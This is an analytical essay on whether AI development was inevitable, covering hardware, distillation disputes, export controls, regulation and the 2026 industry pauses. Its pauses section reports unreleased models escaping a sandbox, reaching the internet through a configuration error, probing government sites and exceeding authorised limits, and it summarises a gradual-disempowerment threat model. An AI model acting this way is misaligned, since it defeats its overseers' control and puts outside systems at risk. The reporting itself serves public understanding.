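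The transformer could well be such a winner. Earlier language models read a text one word after another, which left most of a graphics chip idle. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once by multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics chips do very well. Suppose a rival design needs 20 per cent fewer calculations but can use only 15 per cent of the chip's capacity, while the transformer uses 45 per cent. The rival will take 2.4 times as long to train, so a sensible developer will drop it.

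Hooker argues that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to try other approaches. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this argument to diffusion language models, which might be better in the long run but lack efficient hardware. As with the alternatives to light-water reactors, nobody has tried these models on a comparable scale, so the evidence that they would be better is incomplete.

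Hardware seems to explain many of the details. Raschka notes that nearly all of the new components in Kimi K3 make it cheaper to run. Latent attention, for example, is valuable because chips have limited memory, and developers might never have used it if memory were unlimited.

Hardware is a less convincing explanation for the shared mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that switching to the Mamba architecture may not be enough to make models' errors more varied. If models with different designs make the same mistakes, the cause is more likely to be the questions or the training data. This isn't a clean test of the hardware lottery, though, because Mamba's inventors also designed it to run fast on graphics chips.

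Researchers could run two experiments, each training a transformer and a rival on the same data. In the first, both models would use the same number of calculations, however long each takes. In the second, both would train for the same amount of time. If the transformer does better with equal calculations, it has some merit beyond suiting the chips. If it does better only with equal time, its advantage comes from the hardware.

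Researchers could also vary the architecture and the training data separately. The German-English model Soofi S has exactly the same architecture as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano but was trained on different data. Researchers could train a third model, with a different architecture, on Soofi S's data and compare the mistakes the three models make. If Soofi S's mistakes are more like Nemotron's, the architecture matters more, and if they are more like the third model's, the training data matters more.

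It would be harder to find out what developers would have built with different chips. Google and Huawei make their own, but those also specialise in multiplying large tables of numbers. A company has little reason to design a chip for another kind of calculation until a model that needs it has succeeded, and such a model is unlikely to succeed without the chip.

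## How independent the AI developers are

In 2019 Zihang Dai and Zhilin Yang were joint first authors of a paper on Transformer-XL, a transformer that could handle longer texts. Dai later helped found xAI in California, and Yang founded Moonshot AI in Beijing. Both companies now make large language models, but because of this shared background they can't be treated as having arrived at the idea independently.

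When two developers reach the same capability, this is evidence of inevitability only to the extent that they worked independently. The cryptographers at GCHQ and Stanford mostly did, but AI developers have many more links to one another. Some of these links spread methods between companies, while others mainly make the companies likely to succeed or fail together.

### Papers, people and suppliers

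Until about 2022, the leading companies published most of their important methods. Google published the transformer paper, and OpenAI followed with a 2020 study of how a model's errors fall as its size, data and computation grow, and a 2022 account of training models on human ratings. OpenAI has since become secretive, but Chinese developers still publish a great deal. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, thinks almost all the 2025 work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on DeepSeek-R1 in some way, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

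Developers also build directly on each other's released weights. By September 2025 people had downloaded DeepSeek's R1 10.9 million times, and its licence lets anyone train new models on its outputs, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* explains. DeepSeek used R1's answers to retrain models from Alibaba and Meta.

Staff who change companies take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab. Such moves are easy in California, which does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Researchers also move between countries. Yang, for example, took his doctorate in Pittsburgh (Fortune, 2026). DeepSeek is a partial exception, since Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the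 Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers on its papers had studied and worked only in China.

Most developers train their models on much the same text to begin with. At least 30 of the 47 language models that Mozilla examined in 2024 were trained on data from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The web also now contains a lot of AI-generated writing. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that R1's base model will have been trained on some of it, so a developer's model can learn from a rival's even if the developer never uses the rival's model.

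Nearly all the developers also train on Nvidia's chips. Google designs its own, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures both. Some developers rent computers from competitors. Anthropic uses Google's chips, and in 2026 it announced a deal for computing capacity with SpaceX, which owns xAI.

Some developers also share investors or are funded by competitors. Moonshot's backers include Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models, according to Fortune (2026). Google and Amazon own parts of Anthropic, and Nvidia has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Investors probably pass on few technical secrets, but if a handful of them lost faith in AI, several developers could run out of money at once. This makes each developer a less reliable substitute for the others.

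### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. DeepSeek's report on R1 shows how effective distillation is by comparing two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model. The copy trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47 per cent on the 2024 mathematics contest used to test R1 and o1, while the copy trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 scored 73 per cent.

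A model distilled from a rival's is a poor example of independent invention. Soon after R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but they did not publish the training data. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, could not be completely sure they were right, but he pointed out that other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's training recipe and that it seemed to work well enough without such examples.

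Tunstall's point matters more here than whether DeepSeek told the truth. If the published recipe works without OpenAI's outputs, another team could have built a reasoning model with it, even if DeepSeek used those outputs.

OpenAI made a more specific accusation in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026. As quoted by The News, it said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees getting around its access restrictions, and that employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI believed DeepSeek was using the outputs to train R1's successor.

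Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based these attributions on internet addresses, payment methods and account details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also observed MiniMax's campaign while it was under way, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new model within 24 hours of the model's release. An ordinary customer might also switch quickly, but probably wouldn't use a network of fake accounts.

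In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese developers and gave new counts for five of them. The counts cover different periods, so the table includes a daily average.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
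| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These totals are large compared with the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's experiment, but some of the exchanges may never have been used for training. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers. It found that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges, but does not say how many. It also says that Alibaba used Claude to help with its research on training methods and model design, which would mean that Claude influenced Alibaba's models even where they were not trained on its outputs.

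The counts come from Anthropic, which wants to limit Chinese access to chips and cited its February findings as support. US agencies have since supported the general accusation. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory naming six firms, which MeriTalk lists as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the firms' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

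### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a week, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026).

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on 1 July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him and researchers who objected that the officials had offered no evidence. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) also stressed the short interval.

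Epoch AI dates Fable 5 to 9 June, five weeks before K3. This timing is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's outputs alone, but a weaker one against distillation in general. The last stages of training use far less data than the first, so Moonshot could have used Fable's outputs in those stages. It could also have used older models. Anthropic's own September report describes Moonshot's traffic as going overwhelmingly to Opus, which fits the distillation accusation but gives little support to Kratsios's claim about Fable.

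Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that K3 also called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. A developer working independently would have no reason to give its model another model's name, so the error is good evidence that K3 learned from text that Claude had written. It doesn't show how much K3 learned from that text, or whether Moonshot collected the text deliberately or found it on the web.

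Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited the company's own work on attention and training methods. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) adds that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3's release, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. By 30 September, OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of distilling them on a wide scale, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

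Moonshot probably both distilled American models and did substantial work of its own. Nobody has published an estimate of how much worse K3 would have been without the distillation, but the effects of new safeguards may provide one. In October Anthropic said that, in early results, its new safeguards cut the data distillers obtained by 90 to 99 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). If other American companies do the same and the Chinese lag grows well beyond its average of seven months, distillation was probably important. If the lag stays the same, either distillation was not important or the developers have found another way to do it.

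### Knowing that a rival has succeeded

Developers can learn from a rival without copying anything. Once one company has succeeded at something, the others know it can be done. This is a weaker link than distillation because they still have to work out the method, but they know where to spend their money.

Suppose a company has ten promising ideas, each costing $50 million to test, and only one will work. On average, it will test 5.5 ideas before it succeeds, at a cost of $275 million. If it can learn from a competitor's product which idea works, the cost falls to $50 million. Knowing that one of the ideas works may matter more than the saving, because without that knowledge the company might never have started.

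OpenAI's o1-preview showed that reasoning models were possible. Rivals knew OpenAI had used reinforcement learning but still had to find out which kind worked. DeepSeek's report on R1 describes two failed attempts, one that rewarded each step of the reasoning and one that searched through a tree of possible steps. The team did better by rewarding correct final answers.

Rivals had some idea of the approach even before OpenAI announced o1-preview in September 2024. In August, Charlie Snell and colleagues at Berkeley and Google DeepMind reported that a small model given more computation when answering could sometimes outperform a model 14 times larger. Their paper is good evidence that others would have pursued the idea without o1. But the press had been reporting rumours of a reasoning project at OpenAI since November 2023, so people outside the company may have known about it.

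Without o1, developers would probably still have built reasoning models, though perhaps not within six months of one another. When one developer shows that an approach works, its rivals turn to it at the same time, so inventions that would have been spread out can appear close together.

### How much eight developers count for

Statisticians have a formula for how much information related cases provide. They use it in surveys, for example, because interviewing eight members of one family reveals less about a country than interviewing eight strangers. If n developers' outcomes all correlate with one another at ρ, they count as

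n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent trials. Here ρ is 0 if the developers' outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together.

With ρ at 0.7, eight developers count as 8 / 5.9, or about 1.4, independent developers. With ρ at 0.3, they count as about 2.6. Adding developers hardly helps when the correlation is high, since even 80 at 0.7 would count as about 1.4. These values of ρ are illustrative. Nobody can measure the real one, because it depends on what would have happened in other histories. Similarity scores between finished models can't replace it, since they measure how alike the models are, not whether their developers would have succeeded or failed together.

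An invented example shows how such a high correlation could arise. Eight developers all depend on one earlier discovery, which had a 50 per cent chance of being made. Each developer has a 92 per cent chance of success with the discovery and an 8 per cent chance without it. The correlation between any two developers' success is then about 0.7, and all eight succeed about a quarter of the time. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance, all eight would succeed only once in 256 attempts on average. Eight successes are therefore quite compatible with the discovery having had an even chance of not being made.

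In the same example, parallel success can establish that removing one developer makes almost no difference once the discovery exists, because the other seven are very unlikely to all fail. Shared investors and chip suppliers make a joint failure more likely in practice, but one company could still drop out without much effect.

### Work under export controls

The best case for independence comes from developers who had to work differently. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia then made the H800, a version of its H100 that met the rules by passing data between chips at less than half the speed. A year later the United States banned sales of the H800 to China too, but DeepSeek had already bought some. It trained R1 mainly on those chips.

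DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3, the model R1 was built on, describes how its engineers coped with the limits of their chips. V3 has many experts spread over many machines, so the chips must constantly exchange data. The engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage the traffic. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up half as much memory as the usual 16-bit ones.

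Meta had no such restrictions when it trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which it released in July 2024. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, whereas V3 uses 37 billion of 671 billion. Meta's training took about 31 million chip-hours and DeepSeek's took 2.8 million, yet V3 did as well or better on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. The two companies therefore reached similar capability with quite different designs and amounts of computing.

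Export controls limit access to chips but not to published research. DeepSeek's engineers could read Meta's papers, and Google researchers had worked on large mixture-of-experts models for years. The comparison between DeepSeek and Meta suggests that nobody needed Meta's quantity of hardware to reach this level of performance in 2024, but it can't show that DeepSeek would have reached it without American research.

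Just Security cites estimates that the United States controls about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 per cent. China trails by only seven months despite this fivefold disadvantage, which suggests that its engineers are resourceful, but distillation and access to restricted chips could also explain part of the result. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of buying servers with banned Nvidia chips and using others in Thailand. If he is right, K3 is a much poorer test than V3.

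Huawei went further in 2025 by training a 718-billion-parameter model, Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 of its own chips, and reported performance comparable to R1's. This is fairly good evidence that Nvidia's chips were not essential. But the model's design was largely familiar, since it used latent attention and 256 experts per layer, as DeepSeek's did.

The most convincing example of independent invention of a particular method also comes from China. In February 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot published papers within about two days of each other on reducing the computation that attention requires for long texts. Both methods divide the text into blocks and have the model select which blocks each token attends to. Neither team could have developed and tested its method in the time between the papers, and Moonshot was already using its version in its chatbot. Unlike Moonshot's, DeepSeek's method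 also keeps a compressed summary of the whole text. The coincidence is easy to understand because both teams could draw on earlier work on sparse attention and badly needed to save computation.

### Who was necessary

By 2023 the main ingredients of a frontier model were public, and several companies could afford to combine them. From then on, no single company appears to have been necessary. Google and Anthropic matched OpenAI's models, and distillation is an unlikely explanation. DeepSeek found workable methods that OpenAI had kept secret. Removing one company would have delayed progress by months, or perhaps a year in the case of GPT-4.

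The claim that any society would have produced these models is much stronger, and the same record provides little evidence for or against it, because every developer had the 2017 transformer paper and an enormous amount of digitised text. They also used either chips descended from Nvidia's video game chips or chips designed later for the same kind of calculation. We can't infer from the lag between OpenAI and Google how long AI would have taken to develop without video games.

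## What differs when capabilities are shared: use, ownership and rules

In February 1996, China's State Council ordered all internet traffic to and from other countries to pass through gateways run by the telecommunications ministry. The same month, the US Congress passed a law that protects most websites from lawsuits over what their users post. The two countries regulated the internet differently even though both used, and still use, the same protocols, the rules by which computers address and exchange packets of data.

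China took its internet protocols from the United States, and computers must share protocols to communicate, so the two countries' use of the same ones isn't evidence that those protocols were inevitable. But technical knowledge can't explain why the two countries control the internet so differently, just as it can't explain the differences between the electricity systems of London and Chicago.

Chinese censors were able to block content without changing the internet's protocols. When someone in Beijing asks for the address of a blocked website, equipment along the route sends back a false one. Researchers at Cambridge found in 2006 that if a forbidden word appeared in unencrypted traffic, the equipment sent both computers a forged message telling them to close the connection. The forgery works because the protocols don't check who really sent such a message.

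President Bill Clinton joked in 2000 that China's attempt to control the internet was like trying to nail jello to a wall. He inferred how a country would use a technology from how the technology worked, and he was wrong. Users can get around China's filters through encrypted connections to servers abroad, but most rely on domestic services, which must remove whatever the government forbids. Russia and Iran have since built filters too, so countries may be converging on state control of the internet rather than the openness Clinton expected.

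### Release and ownership

AI developers have a similar choice about who may use a model. A company that sells access runs the model on its own computers, so it can refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights instead, users can train the model to stop refusing requests, and the company can no longer withdraw the model. A third option is to give access only to selected users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

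| Developer | Who controls it | How people get its leading models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation, which appoints the company's board | Paid access, with the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra only for selected users |
| Anthropic | Shareholders, alongside a trust designed to elect most of the board | Paid access, with Mythos Preview only for selected organisations |
| Google | Alphabet, a listed company whose two founders hold about half the votes | Paid access and Google's own products |
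| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who financed it from his hedge fund | Open weights |

American and Chinese companies have each released both open and closed models, so the choice is not simply a national style. OpenAI published open-weight models in 2025, Meta has published one version of Muse Spark, and Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed. A company can also change its policy with its next model, which is much easier than changing the frequency of an electricity grid.

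Release policy may depend more on a company's competitive position. A developer that is behind has fewer paying customers to lose by publishing its weights, and it gains users and outside help. In that case, DeepSeek might well keep new models closed if it took the lead.

Ownership varies more than release policy, but evidence that it matters is harder to find. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The non-profit had full legal control, but it couldn't use that control against the people the company depended on.

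Ownership of AI companies is also becoming more alike. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, but in 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The foundation kept about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft held about 27 per cent. Anthropic, already a public benefit corporation, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, the largest initial offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Training frontier models costs so much that a company needs a legal form investors will accept. DeepSeek is an exception partly because it trained its early models so cheaply.

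### Rules for similar models

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over the models themselves. Since August 2025, companies offering general-purpose models there have had to document them, and those with the most powerful models have had to assess and reduce serious risks. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

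The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up a team to check its internal controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee receive the findings. The accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

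Some American states have binding laws. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. Fines can be much larger in Europe, where a company with $20 billion in annual sales could face a fine of $600 million.

China's most distinctive recent rules, in force since July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality and form emotional ties with users. A draft from December 2025 would have required these services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. California already had a law on companion chatbots that requires such a reminder every three hours for users known to be minors. This could be called a multiple in law, since two very different governments arrived at nearly the same rule within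 months, although both had seen the same news reports about lonely teenagers and chatbots.

The laws are too new for anyone to know whether they will make AI itself different. A developer that has to write a safety plan for the EU can reuse most of it in California, so the strictest law may become the standard elsewhere. But a rule about what a chatbot may say about the government is much less likely to spread that way.

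### Competition between institutions

A determinist can accept all these differences but argue that they won't last. In a 2015 article on technological determinism, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism he called military–economic adaptationism. Societies try different technologies and ways of organising themselves, and some of these bring wealth or military power. Societies that do without them risk being conquered, losing trade or having to copy their rivals. Eventually, the surviving societies have the powerful technologies and the institutions needed to use them, even if nobody wanted this outcome.

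Japan is a good example. From the 1630s its rulers limited foreign contact, and for two centuries no rival was both strong enough and interested enough to make them suffer for it. American warships arrived in 1853. By 1890 Japan had a conscript army, railways, modern factories and a constitution modelled largely on Prussia's. It kept its emperor and its language, and neither hindered these changes.

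Dafoe thought determinist and constructivist accounts could both be right, at different scales. A historian studying one firm over five years will see people making choices, while one studying many countries over several centuries will see rivalry limiting the choices available. Rivalry has this effect only on features that affect wealth or power. China's internet controls have lasted partly because the country grew rich while they were in place, and they may have helped Chinese companies by keeping American competitors out.

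In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply a similar argument to how people will use AI. They think economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because these institutions need people. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending. Governments depend on the taxes workers pay. If AI does the work instead, companies and governments will have less reason to care what people want.

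Competition pushes companies to leave decisions to AI. A company that has people check every decision will be slower and more expensive, so it will lose business or change its practice. Voters could demand protection, but companies enriched by AI could use their money to influence politics. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose control over its future even if no AI system seized power and each did what its designers intended.

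Kulveit and colleagues reach a conclusion about use close to that of Barnett and colleagues. Shared interests alone don't explain this agreement, because Barnett and colleagues welcome AI that replaces workers, while Kulveit and colleagues fear it could lead to human extinction. But both arguments are about incentives, and neither measures how much business a company would lose by keeping people in charge.

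An expensive requirement doesn't put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals have to meet it too. Autopilots can handle most of a flight, but regulators still require two pilots on large airliners. Two pilots cost more than one, but every airline has to pay for both. Competition therefore eliminates an expensive practice only when some competitors can avoid it. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that AI companies compete across borders and no regulator covers them all.

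*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. Several developers interrupted that progress in 2026.

### Did rivals fill the gaps?

Early in 2026, developers behaved much as Dafoe's mechanism would predict. Since 2023 Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI had already changed its rules in 2025 to let it relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

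In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development.

OpenAI then slowed down alone. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* calls this the second pause in three months. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release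 of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

Between the two pauses, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step and noted that some forms of the second would be legally difficult, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

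According to *We must slow the pace* (Financial Express, 2026), Altman promised the same day to admit evaluators on the same terms, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period.

OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October, after the company used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI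 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

Rivals did not wait for OpenAI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, while OpenAI's training was still suspended, and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Fable 5.2 raised the record on Epoch AI's index much faster than usual. One jump doesn't establish a trend, but progress at the frontier clearly hadn't slowed. OpenAI and Google both released new flagships in the following nine days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) claims that Google's was its fourth Gemini 4 model in about a month, but it is a weak source for that number.

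This is poor evidence that Anthropic or Google sped up because OpenAI had paused. They must have started training most of these models earlier and would probably have released them anyway. But it does suggest that customers who wanted a better model did not have to wait for GPT-6.1 Astra. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that model would have beaten Fable 5.2.

### Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI developers should slow down, but that pausing development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable". On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic also put some general releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

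Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models, although safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. This is a serious objection to any voluntary pause, and one possible answer is to give evaluators access similar to that of employees. The post concedes that the delay was probably real, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share offering prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk.

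Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently didn't consider the delay ruinous, but the rise doesn't prove that they liked it, because index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

A company that pauses for six weeks can also still make more progress than it did the year before. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, which it wouldn't, the remaining 46 weeks at double speed would bring about 77 per cent more progress than the whole of the previous year. A pause sets a company back once, whereas a permanently slower pace leaves it further behind every month. Competition should therefore hurt a company that always works slowly much more than one that occasionally stops. The pauses of 2026 tested only the effect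 of stopping occasionally.

They also show that competition can push companies towards caution. Amodei tells people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages. He has a stake in believing this, but Altman did match Amodei's promise on evaluators within hours. The effect depends on companies needing scarce human researchers. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that if AI takes over the research, those researchers, including the 1,171 who signed the July statement, will lose their influence.

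### Delay, restriction and prevention

A policy can delay a capability, restrict who may use it, or prevent anyone from building it. Success at one is not evidence that the others are possible.

How much one company's pause delays the frontier depends on its rivals. Suppose the leader pauses for p weeks, and the closest rival that keeps working is l weeks behind. If the rival works at its usual speed, the frontier is delayed by

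min(p, l)

weeks, the smaller of the two. A six-week pause delays the frontier by only two weeks if a rival is two weeks behind. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all paused, the closest rival would probably be about four months behind, judging by the lags of early 2026, so together they could delay the frontier by up to four months. In 2026 they did not pause together. Companies have therefore shown that they can delay their own models, but not yet that they can delay the frontier by much.

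The formula assumes that followers don't depend on the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese AI developers depend on American ones. It estimates they would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. The estimate relies on work by the policy group IFP, which found that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals and estimated how far ahead this should put them.

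The result is rough, since it extrapolates from past returns to computing power and there is little direct evidence on distillation. But if it is even partly right, a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. The links between developers make their parallel success weak evidence of inevitability, and they would then also make policy more effective, because progress in one country would partly depend on progress in the other. If American companies succeed in blocking distillation, their lead should grow, but Chinese developers will depend on them less and have less reason to slow down when American companies do.

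The evidence that restriction is possible is much stronger. China has restricted the internet for three decades, and Anthropic and OpenAI have limited some cyber capabilities to selected users. But restrictions on AI may last only as long as the leading developers stay ahead, and the best open-weight models have been only months behind in cyber skills. Once anyone can download a similar model, limiting access to the original achieves little. For restrictions to last longer, the developers who are behind would have to keep their weights closed too, or governments would have to stop them from publishing those weights.

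None of the pauses prevented a capability. OpenAI kept one model from the public, then released another flagship seven weeks after the news that it had shelved the first. But nobody was trying to prevent a capability, so the pauses are weak evidence that prevention is impossible. Countries have occasionally managed it with other technologies. In 1995 they agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army was known to have used them in war, and the ban has largely held. Armies gave up little, because they already had many other ways to disable soldiers. AI developers and governments expect to give up far more by doing without the most capable models, which in Dafoe's account makes an agreement much harder to keep.
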